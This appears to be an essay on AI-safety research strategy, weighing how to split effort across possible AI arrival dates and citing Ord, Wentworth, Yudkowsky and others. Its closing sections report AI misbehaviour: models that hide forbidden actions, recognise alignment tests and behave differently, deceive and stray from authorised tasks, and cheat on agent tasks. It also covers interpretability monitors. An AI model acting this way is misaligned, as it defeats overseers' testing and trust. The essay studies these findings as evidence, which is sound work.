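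Another possible harm is to the field's reputation. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, warned that a large effort that seemed confident AI would arrive early could look silly if it didn't, making it harder to draw attention to later dangers. He thought people could guard against this. They would have to make clear that they are preparing for a possibility, which is harder when prominent forecasts name 2027.

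### What can wait and what can't

Cotton-Barratt argued that many people would be able to work on the risks from AI that arrives late, but only those working now could do anything about the risks from AI that arrives early. For example, people in 2036 will still be able to prepare for AI that arrives in 2045, but not for AI that arrived in 2029. When he wrote, almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to come later than within the next two decades. He suspected that people were neglecting early arrival partly because they feared looking foolish, since anyone who prepares for something unlikely will usually seem afterwards to have wasted the effort.

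A forum post from 2023 illustrates the argument with a planner who has 500 people to work on AI safety and will never have more. AI will arrive in either 10 or 20 years, with equal probability, and each date calls for different preparations. The planner wants to give both sets of preparations the same number of person-years.

Dividing people equally between the two dates from the start doesn't give each date the same total amount of work. Over the first decade, each date would get 2,500 person-years. If AI hadn't arrived by then, all 500 people would turn to the later date and add another 5,000, bringing its total to 7,500, three times that of the earlier date. To make the totals equal, everyone has to spend the first decade preparing for the earlier date and the second decade preparing for the later one.

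The same reasoning works for other probabilities, if the planner wants to divide person-years in proportion to the chance of each date. Over twenty years, 500 people supply 10,000 person-years. If the earlier date has a 20% chance, it should get 2,000 of them, all from the first decade, which has only 5,000. So the planner should spend 40% of the first decade's person-years on a date with a 20% chance. The share is always twice the probability, until the probability passes 50% and the first decade no longer has enough person-years.

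#### A project that needs 15 years

The example assumes that ten years is long enough to prepare for the later date. Suppose one useful project takes 15 years, no matter how many people work on it, because its steps have to happen in order. If the planner starts the project in year ten, it will finish in year 25, which is five years too late, so it has to start by year five.

That is a real exception, but it may divert little work from the earlier date. Everyone can still prepare for the earlier date for the first five years. After that, the amount diverted depends on how many people the project needs. A team of 20 would use 100 person-years before year ten, or 2% of the work that would otherwise go to the earlier date. If the project needed all 500 people, it would use half. Research with many steps that must be done in order often can't use a large team at first, so a field could start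 several such programmes while most of its people keep preparing for the earlier date.

Unlike real researchers, the planner also knows that late arrival means exactly year 20. Suppose AI might instead arrive in any year from the fifteenth onwards. A project that starts now will be ready for all of those dates, while one that starts in year five will miss any arrival before year 20. Each year of delay then adds a year in which AI could arrive before the project is ready, and starting early would still take only a small team.

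#### A growing field

The other unrealistic assumption is that nobody joins the field. If the field grows, the later date will get even more work without any help from today's researchers. This table applies Forethought's range of 10–25% annual growth to the planner's 500 people. The last column gives the probability of early arrival at which all of the first decade's work should go to the earlier date, to keep person-years proportional to probability.

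| Annual growth | Person-years, first decade | Person-years, second decade | Chance of early arrival that justifies the whole first decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 20,700 | 28% |
| 25% | 16,600 | 154,800 | 10% |

With 25% growth, the planner should have everyone prepare for the earlier date for ten years, even if that date has only a 10% chance. Growth makes the argument for deferral much stronger, provided the field grows regardless of what its members do.

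The field might not grow on its own, because somebody has to recruit and train newcomers. That work is itself preparation for AI arriving late, and it can't wait, because growth compounds. Forethought points out that postponing all such preparation has a downside, but also that direct work on short timelines builds a research community that could later move to other problems. If short-timeline projects train newcomers as well as a dedicated programme would, the field can grow without one. If they leave no time for training, the field could end up closer to the first row of the table.

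Money can be saved, but this year's labour can't, and the next decade's labour will arrive in any case. But a funder who spends a whole endowment on the earlier date has nothing left for the later one. If the two dates are equally likely, spending in proportion to probability means setting aside half the endowment for each. Being able to defer work therefore gives this funder no reason to favor early arrival beyond its probability.

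#### Better tools later

Waiting can also make the work easier. *You should delay engineering-heavy research* compares AI research to space travel, where a probe launched in 2025 might reach Alpha Centauri after one launched in 2040 with better propulsion. If better AI tools doubled the speed of research two years from now, a ten-year project started then would take five years and finish three years sooner than if it had started today. The post concludes that people should avoid big technical projects unless there is a clear reason to do them now. Preparing for AI that might arrive in three years is such a reason.

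*Which questions can't we punt?* applies similar reasoning to research on AI strategy. AI assistance and wider human interest should eventually raise the capacity for this research to 100 times today's level, and the post's rough guess is that this will take five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Work done today that only matters after that point could be worth orders of magnitude less than work that helps before it. The post therefore recommends assuming that questions about aligning superintelligent AI can wait, unless there is a specific reason to work on them now.

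It allows exceptions for developing better concepts and for questions that may need many years of successive steps. It also recommends a brief first look at most postponed questions, in case postponing them is a mistake. Because the dividing line is a stage of AI development, the argument also applies within short-timeline worlds. A researcher who expects superintelligence in 2030 would still have reason to work first on the less capable systems of 2028.

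#### Being wrong about the date

Wrongly expecting AI to arrive early is usually a smaller mistake than wrongly expecting it to arrive late. Delaney argues that people who have prepared for early arrival will have time to change their plans if AI is slow, but those who have prepared for late arrival may not have time if it comes early. The exception is again work that nobody can rush at the end, such as building a community.

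Delaney thinks the reasons to act on shorter timelines are a bit stronger overall, and tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's timelines. That year depends heavily on the forecast. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 put a 28% chance on arrival before the next US presidential term, so its 30th percentile is in about early 2029. Ord gave a chance of about 20% within five years and a median of 2038, which puts the 30th percentile between 2031 and 2038. A theoretical programme that needs six years would finish several years after the first date but might well finish before the second.

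## The case for not targeting any single timeline

Some people think researchers shouldn't target any single timeline. Ord wants the field to spread its work over a wide range of dates. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) instead argues that unless AI is very close, its arrival date makes almost no difference to which research is worth doing.

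### Disagreement among forecasters

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord starts from the fact that well-informed people still disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. Anyone confident of a narrow range of dates must think that everyone whose forecast falls outside it is almost certainly wrong. But when two equally good judges disagree, each is closer to the truth only about half the time. The forecasters also come from different fields, and nobody is in a good position to weigh all their evidence.

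Individual forecasters are unsure as well. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 peaked in 2028 but put only a 27% chance on arrival by then. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal, and Ord thinks averaging the three is a reasonable approach. Averaging moves people at both extremes towards the middle. If one expert puts the chance of arrival within five years at 60% and another puts it at 10%, someone who trusts both equally should put it at 35%.

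Disagreement among forecasters is a reason to spread probability across many timelines, but the choice of what to work on also depends on how much leverage the work has in each one. Greenblatt can therefore accept a wide distribution and still favor work on short timelines.

What turns uncertainty into a case for varied work is diminishing returns. Suppose that each doubling of the number of people preparing for a date does the same amount of extra good if AI arrives then. The expected good is:

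Σ w × log(n), summed over the possible dates

If a date has decision weight w and n people are preparing for it, one more person adds value of roughly w ÷ n. When w ÷ n is higher for one date than for another, moving someone to the date with the higher value helps, so the best division makes w ÷ n equal for all dates. The number of people preparing for each date should therefore be proportional to its decision weight.

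The table divides 1,000 researchers in this way, using Kokotajlo's early 2026 estimates of the chance that AI arrives in each US presidential term. The last column assumes, for illustration, that work has twice as much leverage if AI arrives in the current term.

| Arrival | Chance | Researchers, equal leverage | Researchers, double leverage in the current term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 280 | 440 |
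| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 350 | 270 |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 130 | 100 |
| Later | 24% | 240 | 190 |

The last column is similar to what Ord recommends, which is to hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify. Even in that column, nearly 300 of the 1,000 researchers would be preparing for AI that arrives after January 2033. Some of them could start later, for the reasons given in the argument about deferring work, so the share of researchers preparing for early dates this year should be larger than the table shows.

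An individual researcher can't be split across four timelines, and one person's work barely changes the returns for everyone else. That person should look for a timeline that has fewer researchers than it warrants and a project that suits it. For short timelines, for example, Forethought suggests making detailed plans based on existing techniques, and for longer ones, building an AI safety community in China.

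### A book that takes five years

Ord gives the example of writing a book. After *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, he thought there wasn't time for another, but he now thinks that was probably a mistake. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, including time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for publication, plus at least a year for people to read it. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if he could be sure of finishing in time.

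The book has to be 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as good as a project that pays off at once to be the better choice. A ten-year project would keep a little over half its value on Ord's distribution, so it would have to be nearly twice as good. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. He has no data for this, but he points out that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

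Other forecasts imply a much larger discount. Greenblatt gives even odds of fully automated AI research within five years, which would halve the book's value if the book can't help once that happens. With Lifland and colleagues' odds that AI surpasses top experts before 2028, a book started now would keep at most 35–65% of its value, and less after accounting for the chance that this happens between 2028 and when the book has its effect.

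Ord also concedes that the present neglect of AI safety and governance, which favors direct work now, sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. If neglectedness doubled the value of a quick project, the book would have to be 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 times as good as the quick project would be without that increase. With only the risk of being late, the book would have to be 1.25 times as good.

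Slow projects can sometimes meet a standard like that. Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had by donating alone. He also cites Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field of AI governance ten years ago, when Ord didn't know what the term meant. Hundreds of people now work in it. But Ord chose these examples from projects that succeeded, and a researcher estimating the expected impact of a new one also has to count the many organisations and fields that never grow.

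Some of Ord's advice takes much less effort than a five-year project. By 2035, he says, a burst bubble may have eliminated today's leading AI companies, China may lead in chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters want. He advises people to rely less on present conditions and to avoid claims that would discredit them if AI came late. He also thinks they should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever now runs companies and governments. That last piece of advice is harder to follow for someone whose safety method needs a company's cooperation this year.

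### Wentworth's two thresholds

Wentworth ignores most differences between timelines because he thinks putting an alignment idea into practice doesn't take long. He estimates that a team at any time would need about 18 months to implement, test and deploy the best idea available. He suspects the true figure is under six months but has added a margin because people underestimate how long projects take. In his experience, a competent team that needs longer than 18 months for a software project has run into an unsolved research problem.

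If takeoff is more than 18 months away, researchers still have time to find a better idea before implementing anything, so they should do whatever most improves their understanding. That may be running experiments rather than doing theory.

The threshold is longer for decisions about training. A research group might choose between a brilliant young person who needs three to five years of study and an experienced one who can contribute now but won't get much better. Wentworth thinks timelines affect this choice only if AI may arrive within about five years. He says that whether AI takes 10, 30 or 100 years may greatly affect humanity's chances of survival but rarely affects what anyone should do.

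Daniel Paleka objected in the comments that the date is strongly correlated with the kind of AI that arrives first. If it comes within ten years, it will probably resemble current models. If it takes longer, developers may have switched to another architecture, and methods for interpreting transformers, the current design, might fail completely. Wentworth agreed that the architecture matters but thought researchers should ask about it directly, because the architecture that takes off first determines the date.

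Adam Jermyn replied with a counterexample. If humanity permanently lost the ability to make computer chips, AI would take much longer, and researchers would have time to discover designs that use computing power more efficiently. The delay would then change which architecture came first. Wentworth said he would probably accept a narrower claim, that the time until the current architecture takes off affects whether another overtakes it.

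A correlation between when dangerous AI arrives and what architecture it uses is enough to make the date relevant to choosing research. Suppose a method works only on transformers, and the first dangerous AI has a 90% chance of being one if it arrives in five years but only a 40% chance if it arrives in twenty. The method is less than half as valuable in the later case, and a more general method could easily be better. Researchers could ignore the date if they knew the architecture, but they don't, so the date is useful evidence about it.

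Another commenter argued that some ideas, such as a definition of agency, are worth developing only if there is enough time. Wentworth disagreed. He thinks the foundational work that matters solves problems that block many approaches at once, so each solution makes new strategies possible along the way. His own research on abstraction grew out of agent foundations, but he thinks it could also help people build interpretability tools. He doubts that work on agency is on the right track if it doesn't address such a problem.

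If Wentworth is right, even an unfinished theory has some value. If the one in the opening example did three units of good instead of none, the monitor would be the better choice only if the chance of early arrival were above about 82%, rather than 64%. But one example from his own research is thin evidence that foundational work produces useful pieces this regularly.

The commenter jacob_cannell doubted that new theory would have time to matter even on a ten-year timeline. Others had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers were testing aircraft. Likewise, if AI is less than ten years away, most of the theory that will shape it probably exists already, and someone who needs five years to produce a first result will be too late. On this view, the shortest timeline that justifies starting a career in theory is closer to ten years than to 18 months.

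Helm-Burger's reply, *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research* (2022), mostly accepts Wentworth's thresholds but rejects his conclusion. Helm-Burger expected AI in roughly five to fifteen years. He also saw about a 5% chance that within five years an AI system would start improving itself without needing much more computing power, perhaps through a design outside the mainstream. After that, people would have a month or two before it became uncontrollable. Because there might be only five years left, he thought mentoring and research with many successive steps had lower expected value.

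A 5% chance lowers the expected value of a five-year project by only about 5%, so this risk alone gave little reason to change plans in 2022. But Helm-Burger's proposal doesn't depend much on that probability. He wanted a secure, isolated computing environment, free for academics, where researchers could test new AI systems for danger. He argued that the field would need one eventually, so building it too early would waste nothing.

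### What the thresholds imply in late 2026

Wentworth wrote in the comments that timelines matter once takeoff within about 18 months has a "nontrivial probability". He noted that in 2022 most forecasters were very confident takeoff wouldn't happen that soon.

Eighteen months from December 2026 is June 2028, and five years is December 2031. Lifland and colleagues see a substantial chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by June 2028, as does the more cautious Mowshowitz. Even Ord's 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI by December 2031 is enough to affect decisions about training. By Wentworth's rule, then, timelines now matter for both kinds of decision, unless one trusts only forecasts as late as those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

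It doesn't follow that everyone should stop looking for better ideas. Let p be the chance of takeoff within 18 months, and suppose a better idea would do k times as much good as the current best one. Suppose also that work on the better idea helps only if takeoff comes later, and that implementing the current idea helps only if it comes sooner. Implementing now is better when:

p > k × (1 − p), or equivalently p > k ÷ (1 + k)

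If the better idea would do twice as much good as the current one, implementing the current one is the better choice only if p, the probability of early takeoff, exceeds 67%. If the better idea would do four times as much good, the threshold is 80%. A 50% chance of takeoff by mid-2028 would therefore still favor research for anyone who expects it to produce something much better. The threshold is lower if the current idea would remain useful later, as a monitor might.

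The 18-month figure may also be out of date. Wentworth agreed that if implementation became faster, the period in which timelines matter would shrink. AI that speeds up research should speed up some implementation too, so evidence for an early takeoff may also be evidence that teams can wait longer before they implement anything.

But nobody will know when exactly 18 months remain. The commenter ryan_b doubted that anyone would start implementing just because an old forecast had counted down to that point, and suggested watching for the developments the forecast relied on. Ord similarly argues that governments probably won't see the uncertainty resolved until transformative AI is almost here, when only hurried, blunt responses will be possible. A field that waits for certainty may therefore start too late, which is a good reason for some people to keep implementing the best current ideas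 while others look for better ones.

Other writers also think timelines get too much attention. In *Clarifying the kind of timelines work I think is low-importance*, a forum commenter cares whether AGI has at least a 10% chance of arriving within the relevant period, but much less whether its chance by 2050 is one-third or two-thirds, and even less whether its chance by 2030 is 15% or 30%. This is reasonable for a project that would produce results in 2030, because the project would keep 85% of its expected value in one case and 70% in the other, which will seldom change its rank among projects. But if the chance rose from 15% to 60%, the share it keeps would fall from 85% to 40%.

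The leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an indefinite pause on developing the most advanced AI, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that a plan is probably too fragile to pursue if every small change in a forecast affects whether it is worthwhile. That is good advice about small changes, but a ten-year research programme can be well designed and still depend on having ten years.

### How the field divides its effort

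Ord suspects that people already working on AI safety may be betting on AI arriving early, rather than just hedging against it. He hears many more calls for work on very short timelines than on long ones, but admits it is hard to know everything the field is doing. One reader replied that the field isn't hedging well against early arrival either. In the reader's view, too few people are trying to delay AI, and research on problems other than alignment almost never explains how to solve them if AI comes soon. Neither gives a count of researchers or grants.

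Research teams' published plans are better evidence, though only about those teams. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on trying to fully explain neural networks by breaking them down into understandable components and describing how these combine to produce behavior. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the previous year the team had moved towards work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

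Lindsey gives several reasons for the change:

- Reading what models write may become a less reliable way to catch misbehavior, because they do more of their reasoning internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.
- AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.
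- A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going better.

The team's natural language autoencoders are an example of the newer work. One copy of a language model turns the numbers that represent a model's internal state into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used the method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Because training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, the researchers checked these findings with other methods. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey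 says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

These reasons mostly concern problems with current models, and a team could find them convincing even if it expected transformative AI in 2045. The change shows that a prominent team has moved away from a long-term goal, but it isn't strong evidence that its members have short timelines.

Google DeepMind's team made a similar change earlier, partly because of AI timelines. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) want their work to pay off within about ten years and particularly value results within two to five, because they think those are the most important possibilities to influence. They would want to test their progress often even if AGI were 20 years away, because they think long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps and researchers who test each step make faster progress.

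Their own experience supports this. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, models trained to represent a network's internal activity as a larger set of simpler features. They measured success by how accurately the features reproduced the original activity, but later concluded that this was weak evidence of whether the method was useful. When they tried it on practical tasks, it often did no better than simpler techniques.

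An example from Anthropic supports the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's alignment tests, partly because it recognized that they were tests. Lindsey's team found a pattern of internal activity linked to this recognition by comparing a single pair of prompts. When they suppressed the pattern, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

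This is a good argument for testing long-term research along the way, but a weaker one against research that has few useful tests until late, as may be true of agent foundations. Nanda and colleagues are skeptical of such research, but they don't want all ambitious work to stop, and they describe fully reverse-engineering networks as "one bet among several".

Some people are still making that bet. Cammarata, at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that whole networks are much easier to understand than most of the field believed. Researchers had widely accepted superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they run out of room. In 2022, Paleka singled it out as the one recent interpretability finding that might carry over to other architectures. Cammarata now thinks the field misread the original evidence.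 In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses he examined have one main function and only 2–4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of the neurons in an earlier model interpretable.

Better tools account for some of that difference, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job, so Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on models with secret designs, but expects at least some of the techniques to transfer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the company's talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's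 *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

Others are working on the underlying theory. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, an essay written during the Iliad Fellowship, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that researchers still lack a clear account of what a "circuit" in a neural network is, and imagines a fundamental theory of interpretability that would provide one.

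When company teams stop pursuing the long-term goal, each person still working on it makes up a larger share of the effort. That makes joining them more valuable only if the goal is achievable, and the teams left partly because progress was slow. If Cammarata's findings hold for the companies' own models, slow progress will be a much weaker reason to leave, and explaining whole networks may take less time than either team expected.

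## Can extra research still change the outcome if AI comes soon?

The argument from hopelessness depends on research being unable to change the outcome if transformative AI comes soon. A less extreme pessimist might think there is only a 2% chance of getting through its arrival without a takeover in that case. They would still need to know how much an extra year of research would raise that chance, and how much it would raise the chance if AI came late.

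### Playing to your outs

Delaney calls betting on the worlds that can still be saved "playing to your outs". The phrase comes from Magic: The Gathering, a card game in which a narrow defeat counts the same as a heavy one. A player who is far behind therefore gains nothing by limiting the damage, and should instead work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and prepare to draw one. If two of the 40 cards left in the deck would win and the rest would lose, the best move is the one that makes the most of those two, even though the chance of drawing one is only 5%.

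Ladish applied this to AI in 2022, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He was replying to an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who thought AI was almost certain to kill everyone and suggested that people help humanity "die with dignity". Yudkowsky meant that people should keep improving the odds of survival, however bad they were. Ladish thought the two strategies were identical, but found it demotivating to think of the goal as a dignified death.

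For a researcher choosing between timelines, the late arrival of AI can be the equivalent of an out, a card that wins the game. The researcher's choice is harder than the card player's because neither timeline guarantees a win or a loss. The researcher has to compare a world where success is very unlikely with one where it is uncertain.

### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky described a way to make such comparisons in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), an imaginary conversation about a company that builds trading drones and gives almost no thought to security. An investor hopes that expert advice could raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. The expert replies that effort usually multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds are 1,000,000 to 1 against, advice that makes them five times better leaves them at 200,000 to 1 against,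 which is still 0.0% to one decimal place. The same fivefold improvement would raise a project's chance from 15% to about 47%, so that project is much more worth helping.

If P is the chance of success, the odds are P ÷ (1 − P). Taking the logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so research that multiplies the odds by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the log odds, x. The chance of success is then:

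P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Plotted against x, this is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat when P is close to 0 or 1 and steepest at 50%. Its slope is P(1 − P), so a small push of size d changes the chance of success by about:

change in P = d × P × (1 − P)

At a 50% chance of success, P(1 − P) is 0.25. At 2% it is about 0.02, so the same research effort does roughly a thirteenth as much good. It is also about 0.02 at 98%, because research can improve little when success is almost certain. Research therefore does the most good in worlds where the outcome is most uncertain, which may not be the worlds where success is most likely.

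If extra research gives the same size of push whenever AI arrives, the decision weight of a timeline is its probability multiplied by P(1 − P). The table uses a 60% chance of early arrival and a 40% chance of late arrival.

| Chance of success if AI comes early | Chance of success if AI comes late | Weight of early arrival | Weight of late arrival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 0.012 | 0.096 | 89% of the weight on late arrival |
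| 20% | 40% | 0.096 | 0.096 | Exact tie |
| 20% | 90% | 0.096 | 0.036 | 73% of the weight on early arrival |

In every row, success is more likely if AI comes late, but only the first row supports acting as if timelines are long. If you think extra time would make success very likely, you have a reason to work on early arrival, where help is still needed. Betting on long timelines is playing to your outs only if you think success is very unlikely with early arrival and still uncertain with late arrival.

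An estimated chance of success such as 2% can also mean different things. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that alignment is manageable on a short schedule, with a 40% chance of success if it is, and a 95% chance that no research could help. The overall chance of success is still 2%, but the average of P(1 − P) over the two cases is 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.012, compared with 0.02 before. If the 2% is instead the chance that alignment is so easy that nobody could fail, research has no effect on the outcome.

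The same problem affects the long-timeline world. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), an online discussion, one participant suggested that facts nobody knows yet probably determine the outcome for a civilisation like ours, unless success and failure are closely balanced. Another replied that there is "arguably a wager" for assuming they are, because our actions matter more in that case. If the first participant is right, a 40% chance of success may mostly reflect ignorance about how hard alignment is. The table would then overstate how much research can do, and the comparison would depend on how likely a close result is on each timeline.

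Yudkowsky measured "dignity" in log odds, partly because doubling a tiny chance of survival looks pointless as a percentage. Log odds work fine for a single overall chance of survival, since they rise whenever the probability does. But someone who scored each timeline separately in log odds and averaged the scores would give early arrival 60% of the weight in every row of the table. Extra research in a hopeless world would then count as much as research that might decide the outcome.

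### How big the push is

It is a strong assumption that extra research would shift the log odds equally on short and long timelines, because less research will have been done if AI comes soon. In the earlier example of a growing field, an extra person-year made up nearly ten times as much of the total research if AI came in three years as it did if AI came in fifteen. If returns to research are logarithmic, that person-year would also shift the log odds nearly ten times as much.

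That is enough to reverse the result in the first row. Early arrival would get about 54% of the weight instead of 11%, even with a 2% chance of success. It would keep the larger share as long as the chance of success stayed above about 1.7%. At 0.1%, though, the push would have to be 160 times larger to produce a tie, and a smaller field alone is unlikely to make that much difference.

Yudkowsky doubted that more research of the existing kind would help much. In a September 2021 chat with invited participants, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said that most alignment work avoided the hard problems and that more money would mainly produce more low-quality work. He made exceptions for a few people. He thought Paul Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, but said that with ten more researchers like Christiano "something might go right".

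One participant objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that he valued small steps taken over decades just as much, and suspected that the participant had longer timelines and thought alignment was easier than he did. If AI comes in three years, nobody has time to build on a small result, so each one may contribute less than it would over twenty years. This counteracts the advantage of a smaller field. Which effect is stronger depends on whether a result is useful on its own, as an improved monitor is.

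### Convenient assumptions

Yudkowsky also warned against the kind of reasoning that playing to your outs can encourage. In the essay that Ladish answered, he imagined someone who admits that their clever scheme will almost certainly fail, but argues for acting as if it will work because everyone is dead otherwise. His main objection was that such a person stops thinking about the actual world. He thought a particular hoped-for miracle was much less likely than a miracle of some kind, and he expected any survivors to be people who had faced their real situation and were therefore ready when something went better than they had predicted.

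He also thought the habit was hard to stop. Each time people meet another unpleasant fact, he wrote, they say they would be doomed if it were true and assume it isn't, rather than "just pick one comfortable improbability to condition on". He argued that if expected value could ever justify staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could only ever make one such assumption.

Suppose a theorist starts by assuming that AI will come late, which has a 40% chance. For the theory to help, the AI systems of that time must also be agents of the kind it describes, the leading developer must adopt it, and no rival can build an unsafe system first. If each of these three further assumptions has a 30% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 1%. A theorist who counts only the first assumption overestimates the project's expected value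 by a factor of 37. In the break-even condition for slow research, V therefore has to account for the other three.

Acting on long timelines isn't a mistake in itself. A 40% chance is large enough to plan for, and a researcher can choose work for that case while still expecting AI to arrive early. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* contains an example of the same approach applied to short timelines. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, wrote that he often acted on his "10%-timelines", meaning the date by which he gave AI a 10% chance of arriving. Asked for that date, he said maybe 2030 for systems that posed an existential risk. He was planning around an outcome he thought unlikely without changing his forecast to match. He said he might do more unusual theoretical work if his whole distribution moved twice as far into the future.

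Shah also questioned Yudkowsky's use of a "mainline", meaning the course of events one expects. He saw no reason to privilege one story when the future is so uncertain, and preferred to reason from a probability distribution over many. This weakens the charge that planning for late arrival means leaving reality when it is made against someone who thinks AI could plausibly come early or late, because neither case is the single real world. The charge is stronger against someone who gives late arrival a 3% chance, and strongest if that person then stops considering what happens in the other 97%.

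A researcher who bets on long timelines may begin to assume them because it is convenient. Signs of this include giving longer forecasts in conversation and dismissing evidence of faster progress because such progress would make the project useless. Someone choosing by expected value should be willing to abandon the project if long timelines become unlikely enough. The researcher should also not assume long timelines when making other decisions. A theorist on a fifteen-year programme still has reason to support emergency planning for 2028, and would be wrong to tell a government that it has fifteen years.

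Ladish agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger and distinguished comfortable improbabilities from things that must work for humanity to avoid extinction. Any successful plan probably needs several things to go right, so it can be reasonable to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely. Yudkowsky had reasoned similarly in the 2021 chat. He wanted to be able to run sizeable, secret machine-learning projects with trustworthy staff, because humanity would plausibly need such projects to take advantage of any lucky break.

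By this standard, slow research is easiest to defend when most of the futures that go well would require it. *Gearing up for long timelines in a hard world*, the forum post that proposes a theory of advanced AI's internals, meets this standard fairly well. It makes the convenient assumption that timelines are long, but it also assumes that alignment is hard, which makes the researcher's task more difficult. A theory that helps only if AI takes thirty years and uses one particular design would be useful in far fewer futures.

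Commenters on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* raised a different objection, which is that nobody can list all the ways AI might go well, whereas a Magic player can list every card left in the deck. People who pursue the ways they can think of may ruin others they haven't noticed. One commenter pointed out that it is much easier to find a plan that does great damage than one that solves the problem, so the harm done by even a few people drawn to desperate plans could outweigh the benefit of motivating everyone else. Another expected a hundred people acting separately to work at cross-purposes.

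These objections are most serious for drastic attempts to buy time. They matter less for a theorist who spends ten years on the shutdown problem, since a failed theory rules out few other options. The main loss is the other work the theorist could have done. Ladish replied that he knew of no outs, but worked on things that outs might require and hoped someone would find one.

### What near-term work has changed so far

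The table relies on estimates of the chance of success if AI comes soon and of how far extra work would shift that chance. Nobody can measure either directly, but several events in 2026 provide some evidence.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

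A low risk today is poor evidence about what will happen when models are capable of a takeover, because if limited capability is the main protection, it will disappear as models improve. The review doesn't show that alignment work is futile, since studying a model too weak to cause a catastrophe can't establish how well alignment training would hold in a model that could cause one. The review identifies work that researchers could do within months, such as improving monitoring and finding better ways to detect misalignment.

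OpenAI's handling of its GPT-6 models is more direct evidence that near-term work can affect decisions. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

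In 2022 Yudkowsky predicted that managers would ignore a warning that their model might be planning to deceive them, because the evidence would be uncertain and competitors would be close behind. OpenAI had close competitors but still held back a product after poor test results. Somebody had to develop those tests, so short-term alignment work probably changed what a leading company released.

But the delay was short, as OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). We can't tell from these events whether researchers had found and removed the cause of the bad behaviour, or had produced a model that did better on the tests for some other reason. A company that cancels a release may also still use the model internally, where it could help to build its successors. And a company willing to lose a month of sales might still be unwilling to give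 up a decisive lead.

The security startup Gray Swan has compared models from different developers. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
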